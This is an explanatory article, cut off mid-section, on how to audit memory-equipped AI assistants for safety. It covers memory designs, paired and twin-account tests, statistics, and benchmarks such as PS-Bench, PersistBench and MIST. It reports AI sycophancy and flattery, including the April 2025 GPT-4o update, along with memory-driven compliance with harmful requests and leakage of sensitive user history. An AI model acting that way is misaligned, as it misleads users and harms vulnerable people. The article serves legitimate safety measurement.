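# How to audit AI assistants that remember their users

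## What it means for an assistant to remember, and what an audit has to measure

A chat assistant's memory is whatever it keeps about a user from one conversation to the next: saved facts, summaries, or past chats that it can search. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all have memory. The large language models inside these products compute each answer from the text in their input, the context window, and carry nothing over to the next conversation. Memory is software around the model that saves text about the user and later puts some of it back into the input.

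A safety audit of an assistant measures how often it gives harmful answers. The simplest procedure is a stateless test, in which the auditor asks the model each question with no memory and no earlier conversation. This was adequate when everyone who typed the same words got roughly the same answer. Now one person may get a safe answer and another an unsafe one, because the model received different facts about them. Auditors have four main ways to account for this: they can write memories into a test, probe the live product with their own accounts, estimate the rate of harmful answers from the company's logs, or replay real conversations through a new model. The choice depends on how the product uses memory and which number the auditor wants to measure.

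### How today's products remember

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice since introducing it in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the original system wrote short notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that creates memories from many past chats without being asked. A new version, released in June 2026, bases the whole memory system on this process. It also updates entries as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that even the older system had created 96% of the entries in the paper's sample unprompted.

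To answer a user, ChatGPT may draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches the history only when earlier context seems likely to improve the response. Users can read a summary of what the system remembers, and a list of sources may appear under an answer. OpenAI warns that both can be incomplete.

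*Lessons from Studying Every Memory System* (Khemani, 2026) reports on a year of reverse engineering these products. Khemani got ChatGPT to print the profile it held on him, which ran to 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). He reports that this profile is included in every new conversation and that a search tool fetches further detail on demand. A model writes the summary that users can now read from that profile, which a model has itself written from their chats. An auditor who copies the visible summary into a test has therefore probably not copied what the model received, though these are one engineer's observations of a product that changes often.

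Claude now saves short topic files during a conversation, and the user can open, edit or delete each file, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. On paid plans Claude can also search earlier chats, and each search appears in the conversation. By default it stores nothing on health, race, religion, politics and similar subjects, though users can switch this on. It never stores some facts, such as immigration status. This is Anthropic's third design in about a year. Khemani found only search tools in August 2025, with no stored profile, and in September Anthropic began adding a summary that it refreshed every 24 hours.

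Gemini remembers details from past chats under a setting that Google turns on by default. A separate feature, Personal Intelligence, lets users connect Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) says that a user's emails and photos often exceed the model's million-token window by orders of magnitude. Google handles this with "context packing", in which the system searches the user's data, picks out pieces that look relevant and condenses them into the input. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, the system first judges whether instructions, past chats or connected apps would help with the question.

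Memory is only one part of an assistant's state, which is everything besides the current message that affects the answer. State also includes settings, earlier turns, connected accounts and system version. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced one model for the chat tab on paid plans other than Go, the cheapest, and another for Go subscribers and free users. Two people with identical memories could therefore get different answers. Switching memory off doesn't always give an auditor a clean baseline either, because OpenAI reserves the right to use limited context even then in rare, high-risk situations, the kind that safety audits usually examine.

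### Writing, retrieving and using

All these designs fit one simple scheme. Call the user's message x, the memory m, and the rest of the state c. The system takes these in and returns an answer y and an updated memory m′. It does so in three steps:

- Retrieve: r = R(x, m, c), where r is the part of memory that reaches the model's input.
- Use: y ~ A(x, r, c). The sign ~ means that the system draws the answer at random, so the same input can give a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time.
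- Write: m′ = W(m, x, y, c).

The write step may run immediately, as in Claude, or later and over many conversations together, as in ChatGPT's dreaming. A stateless test sets m to nothing and discards m′, so it tests A under only one condition and does not test R or W.

Since y goes into W, the assistant's answers help form the memory it uses for later answers. Khemani describes the resulting loop, in which the profile shapes new chats and the next update works material from those chats into the profile. Errors can circulate through this loop too. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that memory can become "silently authoritative", meaning that the system reuses a passing remark or a planted falsehood as if it were established knowledge. Their paper is a perspective piece and gives no estimate of how often this happens.

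Each of the three steps can fail on its own. Khemani's profile contained a writing failure. It recorded that he had travelled to both Thailand and Turkey in 2025, on overlapping dates, but he has never been to Turkey. He had only discussed the two countries with ChatGPT as alternatives, then settled on Thailand in a conversation with his partner. In another writing failure, described by Venkatachary, Gemini infers from a ticket receipt that the user likes heavy metal, but the tickets were a present for a brother. Retrieval fails when the right information exists but does not reach the model. For example, Gemini may find only a fraction of last month's activities when asked to summarise them.

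A memory can also be accurate and reach the model, yet still do damage. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, asked ChatGPT to put a pelican costume on his dog in a photograph. ChatGPT also added a sign he had not requested for Half Moon Bay, the town where he lives. The same feature spoiled his test of how well a model could guess where a photograph was taken. He realised that the model could tell his location from earlier chats, and he had to start again. Anyone who tests a product from an account they also use for other things runs the same risk.

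These cases are mostly harmless, but the same distinction applies to dangerous ones. Suppose a user mentions in March that she is recovering from an eating disorder, then asks for a strict diet in June, and the assistant supplies one. The assistant may never have saved the fact, which would be the intended behaviour under Claude's default rule on health. It may have saved the fact but not retrieved it, because the retrieval step treated her message as an ordinary cooking question. Or the fact may have been in the model's input and the model wrote the diet anyway. The harmful answer is the same in all three cases, but each needs a different repair, so a developer cannot work out what to fix from an audit that records only the answer.

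The makers test memory, but the results they publish concern usefulness. OpenAI checks whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows stated preferences, and keeps up with the passage of time. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that between the 2025 and 2026 systems, recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. A system could score 100% on all three and still give the woman in the example a strict diet, because she asked for one. Anthropic writes only that it applies safeguards to memory and evaluates it.

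### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

An episode at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell how much memory contributed to a failure. On 25 April 2025 the company finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

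The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and so did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while the company tracked aggregate measures such as ratings and usage. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

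OpenAI said that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of memory broadly increasing it. It did not say how many cases it had seen, how much worse they were, or how it had looked for a broad effect. It also did not separate two possible causes, the update's change to memory and the material already in users' memories. ChatGPT could suddenly draw on much more of that material because, according to Willison, it had gained access to users' whole chat history on 10 April, two weeks before the update.

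OpenAI's two statements are compatible. Memory could have done a lot of harm to a few people and almost none to everyone else, which would hardly have changed an aggregate measure. Memory may also have hardly mattered. Telling these two cases apart would require measuring something other than an average.

### Four quantities

An audit may measure the failure rate across all users, the change that memory causes for one user, the failure rate among the worst-affected users, or the change over months of use. These measures can differ greatly within a single product.

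Suppose 2% of users have memories that lead to failures in 20% of their answers, while the other 98% see failures in 0.1% of theirs. The failure rate across all users is then 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00498, or about 0.5%. A test whose invented users resemble only the majority would find a rate of 0.1%, about a fifth of the true rate. Neither figure shows that some people get an unsafe answer one time in five, or that 2% of users account for 80% of all failures.

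The average also depends on whether it counts users or answers. The calculation above assumes that everyone asks the same number of questions. If the affected users ask five times as many as the others, which is plausible if memories fill up through heavy use, about 1.9% of all answers are failures.

To measure how memory changes the failure rate for one user, the auditor compares that user's rate with the rate on the same questions when the memory is empty. In the example, if memory explains the whole gap, the effect is 19.9 percentage points for an affected user and zero for anyone else. Averaged over all users, it is 0.4 points, which a coarse test could easily miss. Measuring the effect for one user requires repeated comparisons, because even an affected user gets a safe answer four times out of five. Google lets Gemini users regenerate an answer without personalization, but this gives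 only one comparison, from which an auditor can learn very little.

The failure rate among the worst-affected users, 20% here, is the hardest to measure because the auditor must first find one of those users. Ten users drawn at random include at least one affected user with probability 1 − 0.98^10, about 18%. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs 149 users. The auditor also needs 14 answers from each, since it takes that many from an affected user to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The total is 149 × 14 = 2,086 answers.

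Asking each user only one question reveals the average failure rate, but not whether failures are concentrated in a few users. With 748 users, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching at least one failure from the affected group, at about a third of the effort. But a product that fails every user 0.5% of the time would produce the same expected results as one that fails a few people badly. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs repeated answers from the same user. This creates a smaller problem, because chance failures can make ordinary users look badly affected. Among about 146 ordinary users with 14 answers each, about two failures will occur by chance, and anyone with one failure in 14 appears to have a rate of 7%. The auditor has to test the suspicious cases again on new questions before calling them badly affected.

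To measure change over months of use, an auditor has to follow the same users over time. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that safety testing of systems with memory should look at whole trajectories, since a system can pass every single-turn test while risk builds up across sessions. But the product changes over those months too. Suppose an account's failure rate climbs from 2% in January to 20% in June. Some of that increase may come from the growing memory and some from new models. Testing an account with an empty memory on both dates helps separate the two effects. If its failure rate rose from 0.1% to 5%, product updates explain about 5 of the 18 percentage points and memory explains the remaining 13. This calculation assumes that updates affect both accounts equally. That assumption fails when a company replaces the memory system itself, as Anthropic did in 2026, because the change barely affects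 an account with an empty memory.

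## The case for testing with memories written in by the tester

The stateless test is worth keeping. It needs only a list of questions and access to a model, so it is cheap to run. Every model gets the same input, which makes scores comparable, and anyone with the list can repeat the test a year later. Researchers have also built large sets of harmful questions for it, and newer tests of memory still draw on them.

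A tester can keep most of these advantages while adding only a memory they wrote. The tester places it in the model's input where the product would place its own, asks the same question with and without it, and compares the answers. Since the user is invented, the tester knows everything about them and can present the same user to every model. Of the three steps of writing, retrieving and using memories, this tests only the last. To test the other two, the tester can give invented conversations to memory software and let it save and search them. Both methods measure how much a particular memory changes the failure rate, but not how many real users have a memory like it.

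### The paired comparison

Take again the woman who is recovering from an eating disorder and asks for a strict diet. The tester sends her question to one model in three versions:

- with no memory
- with a relevant memory, which mentions the eating disorder
- with an irrelevant memory of the same length, say about her plans for a new kitchen

Everything else stays the same, including the settings and the sentence that introduces the memory. The tester collects several answers to each version, since answers vary by chance. A judge, usually another language model, marks each answer as safe or harmful without knowing which version produced it. The judge has to know about the eating disorder, since the same diet would be harmless for most people.

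Call the shares of harmful answers p₀ with no memory, p_R with the relevant memory and p_I with the irrelevant one. Then:

p_R − p₀ = (p_R − p_I) + (p_I − p₀)

The left side is the total effect of the relevant memory. The first bracket is the effect of its content, and the second is the effect of having any memory in the input. The tester calculates these differences for each question and averages them. They can be negative, because in this example a good model would give fewer harmful answers with the relevant memory than without it.

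Comparing answers to the same question with and without a memory makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a tester asks 400 questions both ways and counts 80 harmful answers with the memory and 60 without it, a difference of 5 percentage points. If the tester treats these as two separate groups, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, and chance remains a plausible explanation. Now suppose the tester compares the answers question by question and finds that 52 questions drew a harmful answer both times, 28 only with the memory and 8 only without it. The standard error falls to 1.5 points, and if the memory made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 would occur roughly one time in a thousand.

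The test includes an irrelevant memory because adding any memory changes more than the facts available to the model. For example, it also adds an introduction to those facts. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, gave models an earlier conversation in which a user had defended a wrong moral choice, then asked about that choice. Models that had answered correctly without the conversation switched to the user's view in 12.6% of cases when the conversation had a minimal introduction, and in 21.4% when the same text had the introduction normally used for memories.

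The amount of material in memory may also matter. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues tested agents that run commands on a developer's computer. In each of 20 tasks, the agent's memory held a note that would expose a password or similar secret if the agent followed it uncritically. The researchers kept the note unchanged and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated material. Failures rose from none of the 20 tasks to between two and seven, depending on the model and platform. A tester who compared only a full memory with an empty one would have blamed the note. The added material was about configurations and services, though, so its subject may have contributed as well as its length.

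Controls can also show that the obvious explanation of a result is wrong. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired 2,400 harmless requests with histories that contained a sensitive disclosure, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how much it drew on the history unasked. The four models' average scores ranged from 0.0 to 2.0 with only a neutral preference in memory, and from 13.2 to 48.6 with only the user's own disclosure. With sensitive material from a different person's case, the averages ranged from 7.4 to 63.0, and two of the models scored higher than they had with the user's own disclosure. Without that control, relevance would have seemed to explain the result. Xu and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive, because the memories also differed in other ways, such as format.

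### PS-Bench: ordinary memories and harmful requests

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PS-Bench, which tests whether truthful, everyday memories make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers gave five memory frameworks (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) the conversations of ten fictional people from LoCoMo, a public collection of long dialogues. Each framework wrote its own memories. The researchers then asked 750 harmful questions, most from existing safety benchmarks, in eight categories such as self-harm, financial crime and hate speech. Each framework retrieved three memories per question. The comparison system used the same prompt without any facts about the user.

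The test measures the attack success rate, which is the share of questions that get a harmful answer. Despite the name, nobody in this test attacks the memory or disguises the question. An automatic judge marked the answers and agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160.

| Model | No memory | Lowest rate with memory | Highest rate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% (A-Mem, up 69.0%) | 29.3% (MemU, up 102.3%) |
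| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% (Mem0, up 15.8%) | 29.7% (A-Mem, up 28.2%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% (Mem0, up 69.3%) | 24.9% (MemU, up 112.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% (Mem0, up 61.6%) | 22.2% (A-Mem, up 157.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% (Mem0, up 137.9%) | 30.9% (LDAgent, up 243.7%) |

Guo and colleagues summarise these results as a rise of 15.8% to 243.7% over the rate of harmful answers without memory. In absolute terms, the rise ranges from 3.7 to 22 more harmful answers per hundred questions.

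The relative rise shows how much memory changed a system, but the absolute rate is also needed to show how dangerous the system is to use. GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful answers rose by only 28% with A-Mem, yet it ended almost level with DeepSeek's, which had more than tripled. Relative rises are also unstable when the starting rate is low. On self-harm questions, A-Mem raised DeepSeek's rate from 1% to 39.8%, a fortyfold increase. There were only 100 such questions, so the 1% is a single harmful answer. If there had been two, the increase would have been twentyfold, though the absolute difference would have hardly changed.

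The absolute rates also weaken the case for using the stateless test to compare models. DeepSeek looked much safer than GPT-4o-mini without memory, but it was the worst of the five models with LDAgent.

Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to "intent legitimation", in which a memory provides an innocent reason for a request, so the model treats it as acceptable. To test this, they added 50 invented dialogues on five themes: irritability, depression, disease, money trouble and loneliness. With GPT-4o, harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the theme, and stayed level or fell in the others. In Qwen3-8B, they also found that retrieved memories shifted the model's internal representation of harmful questions towards that of harmless ones.

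The main comparison doesn't include an irrelevant memory. The theme experiment partly makes up for this, but one of the paper's examples fits the explanation badly. A user asks how to rewire a pottery kiln so that it can melt identifying marks off metal. The model refuses without memory, but with A-Mem it starts to suggest upgrades. The retrieved memories were about hiking, cycling and camping, which hardly justify the request. Perhaps any friendly personal detail would have had the same effect.

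In another extension, Guo and colleagues had a model write 1,986 harmful questions to suit each person's life. They conclude that memory does more damage when the question fits the user, but their results support this for Qwen3-235B and not for GPT-4o-mini. For Qwen3-235B, the average effect of memory over three frameworks grew from 10.6 to 14.1 points. For GPT-4o-mini, the new questions were already riskier without memory (28.4% against 23.1%), and memory added 5.3 points, slightly less than the 5.7 it had added before.

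The effect also varied between people. With Qwen3-235B and MemOS, the rate rose from 15.8% to 40.8% for Deborah, who has lost close family and friends, and from 6.6% to 15.9% for Evan, whose conversations are mostly about daily routine. Ten people are too few to show how large such differences can get.

Giving the model more memory made the results worse. For GPT-4o-mini with LDAgent, the rate was 25.1% with one retrieved memory and 31.2% with ten. Adding a description of the user's personality to the usual three memories raised it from 28.1% to 33.6%. This matters for products like ChatGPT, which, according to Khemani, includes a profile in every new conversation. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found, across 13 models, that user profiles were the main cause of irrelevant personal references, narrowed answers and sycophancy.

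### PersistBench: memory that leaks, flatters or helps

A model that ignores its memory would do well on PS-Bench but would make a poor product. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes 100 cases in which a good answer requires the memory. The other 400 are split evenly between cross-domain leakage, where a memory from one area of life distorts an answer about another, and memory-induced sycophancy, where a stored belief or trait makes the model agree when it should be objective. Each case is a question with a list of 4 to 16 memories, which the researchers put into a system prompt modelled on those of real products.

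Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage, 97.8% for sycophancy and 16.5% for helpful memories. Leakage ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o leaked in only 13% of cases, but it also failed to make full use of a helpful memory in 53% of the helpful cases, so its low leakage rate may come partly from not using memory much. Gemini 3 Pro failed 4% of the helpful cases and all the sycophancy cases.

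The scoring rule raises the failure rates for leakage and sycophancy. The researchers drew three answers per case and counted the case as failed if any one of them was bad. A model with a 53% failure rate under this rule could fail on as few as 22% of individual answers. But the rule alone cannot explain the 97.8% failure rate for sycophancy, which still implies that at least 72% of individual answers were bad.

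The cases were also selected by a search program, which generated variations of each one and kept those that made three target models fail. The researchers then checked the best ones on three further models and by hand. Pulipaka and colleagues argue that the sycophancy cases still approximate the risk in real use, but that is hard to accept because the same kind of search produced them. The rates are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often failures occur in real use.

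PersistBench also has a kind of irrelevant-memory control for leakage, in which the researchers randomly swapped memory lists between cases. Leakage failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their former level. The swapped lists were about as long on average, so length alone cannot account for most of the leakage. For sycophancy, the control was to switch memory off. This reduced failures substantially, but it does not separate the effect of the stored belief from the effect of having any memory at all.

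### MIST: what memory software leaves out

PersistBench starts from finished memories, so it cannot detect errors in writing them. Bensal and colleagues tested that step with the MIST benchmark. They took 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas and invented a plausible misconception for each. One model then played a user who holds the misconception, and another played an assistant who politely corrects it. They gave the conversation to one of three commercial memory services, Mem0, MemOS or Zep, and asked five models the original question, supplying whatever the service retrieved. For comparison, the models also answered with no context and, separately, with the full conversation.

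The full conversation is a valuable control because it contains everything the memory service received. The sycophancy rate here is the share of questions that a model answered correctly with no context but got wrong by choosing the user's option. On the moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 1.6% with the full conversation and 40.2% with Mem0. GPT-5.2 went from 6.1% to 41.0%, and Kimi K2.5 from 16.2% to 69.8%. The effect was much smaller on the science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2 went from 1.5% to 4.3%. Memory raised the rate in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, service and subject. The exception was MiniMax 2.5 with MemOS on science.

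This failure probably happens because the services save what the user said and drop the assistant's correction. When the assistant argued firmly against the user's moral view instead of supporting it, Mem0's rate barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. Zep's fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, apparently because it saves more of what the assistant said. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. Stateless tests and tests that give the model the whole transcript would both miss this failure.

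### Holding the question fixed while the history grows

The studies so far look at memory at one moment. Measuring how risk changes as memory fills up is harder, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues show. They ran an email agent with memory through 1,867 messages, dated January 2000 to August 2001, from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's violations increased over time, but so did the violations of an agent with no memory, because the emails themselves became more numerous and more sensitive as the company failed.

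Their solution is to keep the test questions, or probes, the same and vary only the history. The tester empties the memory, replays the first ℓ interactions to build it up, and freezes the result as a snapshot. The tester then puts the probes to the agent in read-only mode, so that neither the probes nor the answers enter the memory. The procedure repeats with a longer history, here every 200 interactions with 40 probes each time. The memory-induced violation rate for memory design a is:

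q_a(ℓ) = average of U_a(x, ℓ) over all probes x

U is 1 if the judge finds the answer with memory unsafe, the answer to the same probe without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved. Otherwise, U is 0. This is a strict way to assign blame, but it measures only the harm that memory causes, not memory's net effect. In the earlier example with 400 questions, it could count the 28 that failed only with memory but would ignore the 8 that failed only without it.

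The researchers applied this to eight memory designs in a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registrar's office and the Enron mailboxes. In the simulated offices, the rate rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for designs that search the whole history. For a design that keeps only recent items, it mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Shuffling the history did not remove the upward trend, which suggests that the amount of stored material matters more than its order. The probes came from a set on which at least one design had already failed, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues warn against treating the rates as estimates of prevalence. They report the same upward trend, at lower rates, on harmless probes drawn at random.

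A snapshot also lets an auditor test every model with the same memory and keep one probe from affecting the next. But because the history stays fixed, the test cannot show whether memory gets worse over time as the assistant's own bad answers are added to it.

### The repairs that researchers tested

Because the tester controls the memory, the same design can test a fix. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, changed only the layout of PersistBench's memories, sorting the usual flat list under headings such as health, finance and family. Other researchers changed what the model received or how they told it to use memory.

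| Repair | Failures before and after | Usefulness before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder not to let personal facts excuse a request (Guo and colleagues, MemOS) | Harmful answers: 28.7% to 19.6% | Answer-overlap score: 35.6 to 37.6 |
| Same reminder (Guo and colleagues, A-Mem) | Harmful answers: 29.7% to 24.1% | Answer-overlap score: 24.4 to 15.3 |
| Strict similarity threshold for retrieval (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Leakage: 50% to 0% | Failures on helpful memories: 20% to 97% |
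| Separate model selects the memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Leakage: 50% to 31% | Failures on helpful memories: 19% to 27% |
| Memories grouped by topic (Hannoon and colleagues) | Leakage: down 8.8 points from 56.2% | Failures on helpful memories: 23.3% to 20.7% |
| Summary of the conversation instead of extracted facts (Bensal and colleagues, Mem0) | Moral sycophancy: 41.0% to 12.8% | Recall accuracy: 73.6% to 75.7% |

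The strict threshold removed leakage by removing nearly all memory, as the helpful cases show. Grouping by topic reduced leakage less but did not make memory less useful. It did little to reduce sycophancy, which stayed near 95%. This makes sense, because a stored belief about the question's subject will be filed under the same topic.

With the reminder in PS-Bench, MemOS scored below the 23.1% that the same model scored without memory. The reminder also tells the model to refuse whole classes of requests, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with memory. Adding the reminder to the system without memory would show how much. Wording can have a large effect. When Xu and colleagues added one sentence urging restraint to Mem0's prompt, unasked use of sensitive history fell to 0.3 or less for all four models. However, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*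 found that having a model reflect on its answer removed superficial references to the user's profile but not the deeper bias.

Bensal and colleagues do not recommend their summaries as a finished product, because they have no way to update the summaries when facts change. They take the result as evidence that the problem comes from how current services extract memories, not from memory itself.

### Invented users, substitute software and single questions

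The main weakness of this approach is that its users are invented. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their dialogues and questions may not capture how harmful intentions emerge in real conversations. Bensal and colleagues asked people to rate the realism of both their invented conversations and real ones. Most raters found 90% of the science conversations and 76% of the moral ones at least partly realistic, compared with 94% of the real ones. But only 38% of the science conversations had at least one rater who called them very realistic, compared with 96% of the real ones. The natural way to check results from invented users is to measure sycophancy with real users' contexts.

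Most of these tests also put the harmful question in a single message. Guo and colleagues did this for efficiency. Pulipaka and colleagues checked whether this matters by placing 150 of their questions at the end of longer conversations with a simulated user, and failure rates stayed close to those for single questions. That result is reassuring for leakage and sycophancy, but less so for requests like those in PS-Bench, where a real user who is refused may rephrase the question or explain why they need the answer.

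The software tested is a more serious limit. The office experiments used memory designs from research. PS-Bench ran two of its five frameworks locally and reached the other three, Mem0, MemOS and MemU, through their official online services. MIST used only commercial services, which Bensal and colleagues defend on the grounds that the companies' customers use these same services. They expect their figures to become outdated as the services improve, but see the benchmark as the lasting contribution because anyone can run it on a new system. None of these studies ran the memory inside ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, however, and PersistBench's lists of about ten memories are far shorter than the profile that Khemani extracted from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's background process might save a dangerous detail that Mem0 would drop, or Gemini's search might fail to find a detail that had been saved. A tester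 who writes the memory straight into the input bypasses both the saving and the search.

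## The case for testing the live product through user accounts

An auditor can test the memory in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini by opening a user account, chatting until the assistant has saved something about them, and then asking the test questions. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five assistants through their websites because the companies' APIs lack long-term memory. On the website, the company's software decides what to save and retrieve, and the company's hidden instructions and safety filters also apply.

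Account testing also makes the auditor independent of the company. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) note in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that companies treat their systems as trade secrets and rarely let outsiders inspect them. But anyone can open an account. The auditor chooses the questions, sees what a customer would see, and doesn't have to tell the company which accounts are part of the test.

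Researchers call an account they run as an invented user a sock puppet, or a constructed account. They used such accounts on search engines, social networks and YouTube before chat assistants had memory, and their main safeguard against false results comes from that work.

### Twin accounts

Suppose an auditor wants to know what ChatGPT does for the woman recovering from an eating disorder. The auditor opens account A, mentions the recovery in an ordinary conversation, and gives the memory time to form. On account B, the auditor has the same conversations but mentions a new kitchen instead of the recovery. The auditor then starts a new conversation on each account and asks for a strict diet. The earlier remark can affect the answer only through memory.

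If A gets a refusal and B gets a diet, memory may be the reason. But the assistant draws its answers at random, and the company may be trying out a new model on one of the accounts. The auditor therefore adds a twin, A′, with the same settings and the same messages as A. If d is any measure of how much two accounts' answers differ, then:

effect of the remark = d(A, B) − d(A, A′)

This control comes from research on web search. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), which extends a 2013 paper, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts, and ran 80 searches from each person's browser. Two fresh accounts ran every search at the same moment, and how often their results differed gave the level of noise. Real users' results differed from a fresh account's more often than the two fresh accounts' results differed from each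 other, by 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing.

The researchers then built accounts that differed in one trait, such as age, gender or browsing history, and added a duplicate to each set. The accounts ran 120 searches a day for 30 days. Only location and being logged in produced larger differences in the results than those between duplicate accounts. Without the duplicates, the researchers could easily have mistaken ordinary noise for an effect of gender.

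Hannák and colleagues also found that one search could affect the next. A search for Hawaii followed by one for a clothing chain brought up the chain's Hawaiian shops. On Google this effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited eleven minutes between searches. Waiting doesn't help with an assistant that has memory, because it is designed to carry information over. Every test question may change the account, and an outside auditor cannot freeze the memory as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did.

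Accounts that start with the same history can also come to behave differently, because the assistant's answers vary by chance and may be saved to memory. Asking one account the same question many times does not reveal these differences, so the number of accounts matters more than the number of answers. Suppose accounts with the same history fail 10% of the time on average, but the rate varies between accounts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 1,000 answers from one account, the standard error of the estimated average is about 5.1 points. Spreading 1,000 answers over 20 accounts reduces it to about 1.5 points.

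### When a difference is too large

The auditor still needs a rule for deciding when two users get treatment that is too different. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose one for social media feeds. The auditor picks two hypothetical users, x and x′, who differ only in something that should not matter, such as sexual orientation under a rule about advertising. The platform shows each of them m items, drawn at random from a distribution with parameters θ(x) or θ(x′). The auditor estimates both sets of parameters from the feeds and flags the pair if:

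(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ I(θ̃) (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2/m) χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

The left side is the squared difference between the estimates, weighted by the Fisher information I, which measures how precisely the parameters can be estimated from the items. On the right, r is the number of parameters and χ²ᵣ(1 − ε) is a cut-off from the chi-squared distribution. With large samples, the probability that the test flags a pair the platform treats identically is at most ε.

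In an audit of an assistant, each item could be one answer, either harmful or safe. The only parameter is then the rate of harmful answers, p, and for ε = 5% the rule becomes:

(p̃ − p̃′)² / (p̃(1 − p̃)) ≥ 7.68/m

Suppose the assistant gives harmful answers to 2% of one user's questions and 6% of the other's. With 100 answers each, the left side is 0.082 and the right side is 0.077, so the test flags the pair. If the auditor enters the users in the opposite order, the left side is 0.028 and the pair passes. Cen and Shah point out this asymmetry and suggest running the test both ways or evaluating I at the average of the two estimates. With 300 answers each, the right side drops to 0.026 and the test flags the pair in either order.

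Cen and Shah's method needs no data on how people react to what they see. They choose the estimator that extracts the most information from a feed, which they call the "most gullible user" because its decisions depend more on the feed than any real person's would. The platform passes if even this user would make the same decisions after seeing either feed.

The guarantee assumes that the items are independent, and they aren't if one answer enters memory and influences the next. It also covers only one pair at a time. An auditor who tests 100 pairs at ε = 5% and fails the company if any pair is flagged would fail a fully compliant company 99.4% of the time. Cen and Shah therefore allow the auditor to accept a set share of flagged pairs. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) also relaxes the standard of exact equality. It sets a lower threshold for differences small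 enough to accept and a higher one for differences large enough to reject, and relates the number of samples to the gap between the two.

Running the test on twins first would show whether its false alarms stay near 5%. The auditor also has to choose pairs for which equal treatment is the right standard. The woman with the eating disorder should get a different answer about diets, but an assistant that ignored her history and gave her the same answer would pass the test.

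### What three accounts cannot establish

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, studied whether ChatGPT adapts its answers to a user's politics. They opened three accounts. In one, they expressed views typical of Republican voters on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccines, and in another, the Democratic counterparts. They switched memory off in the third and used it to collect neutral answers, as well as answers for both personas with the views entered as standing instructions. They asked eight questions, such as how to improve America, most of them only once.

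They conclude that the answers matched each persona's politics. The Republican versions used words like "local" and "economy" more often than the Democratic versions, which used "global" and "democracy" more. When asked how to improve the world, the Republican version with standing instructions proposed secure borders and church programmes.

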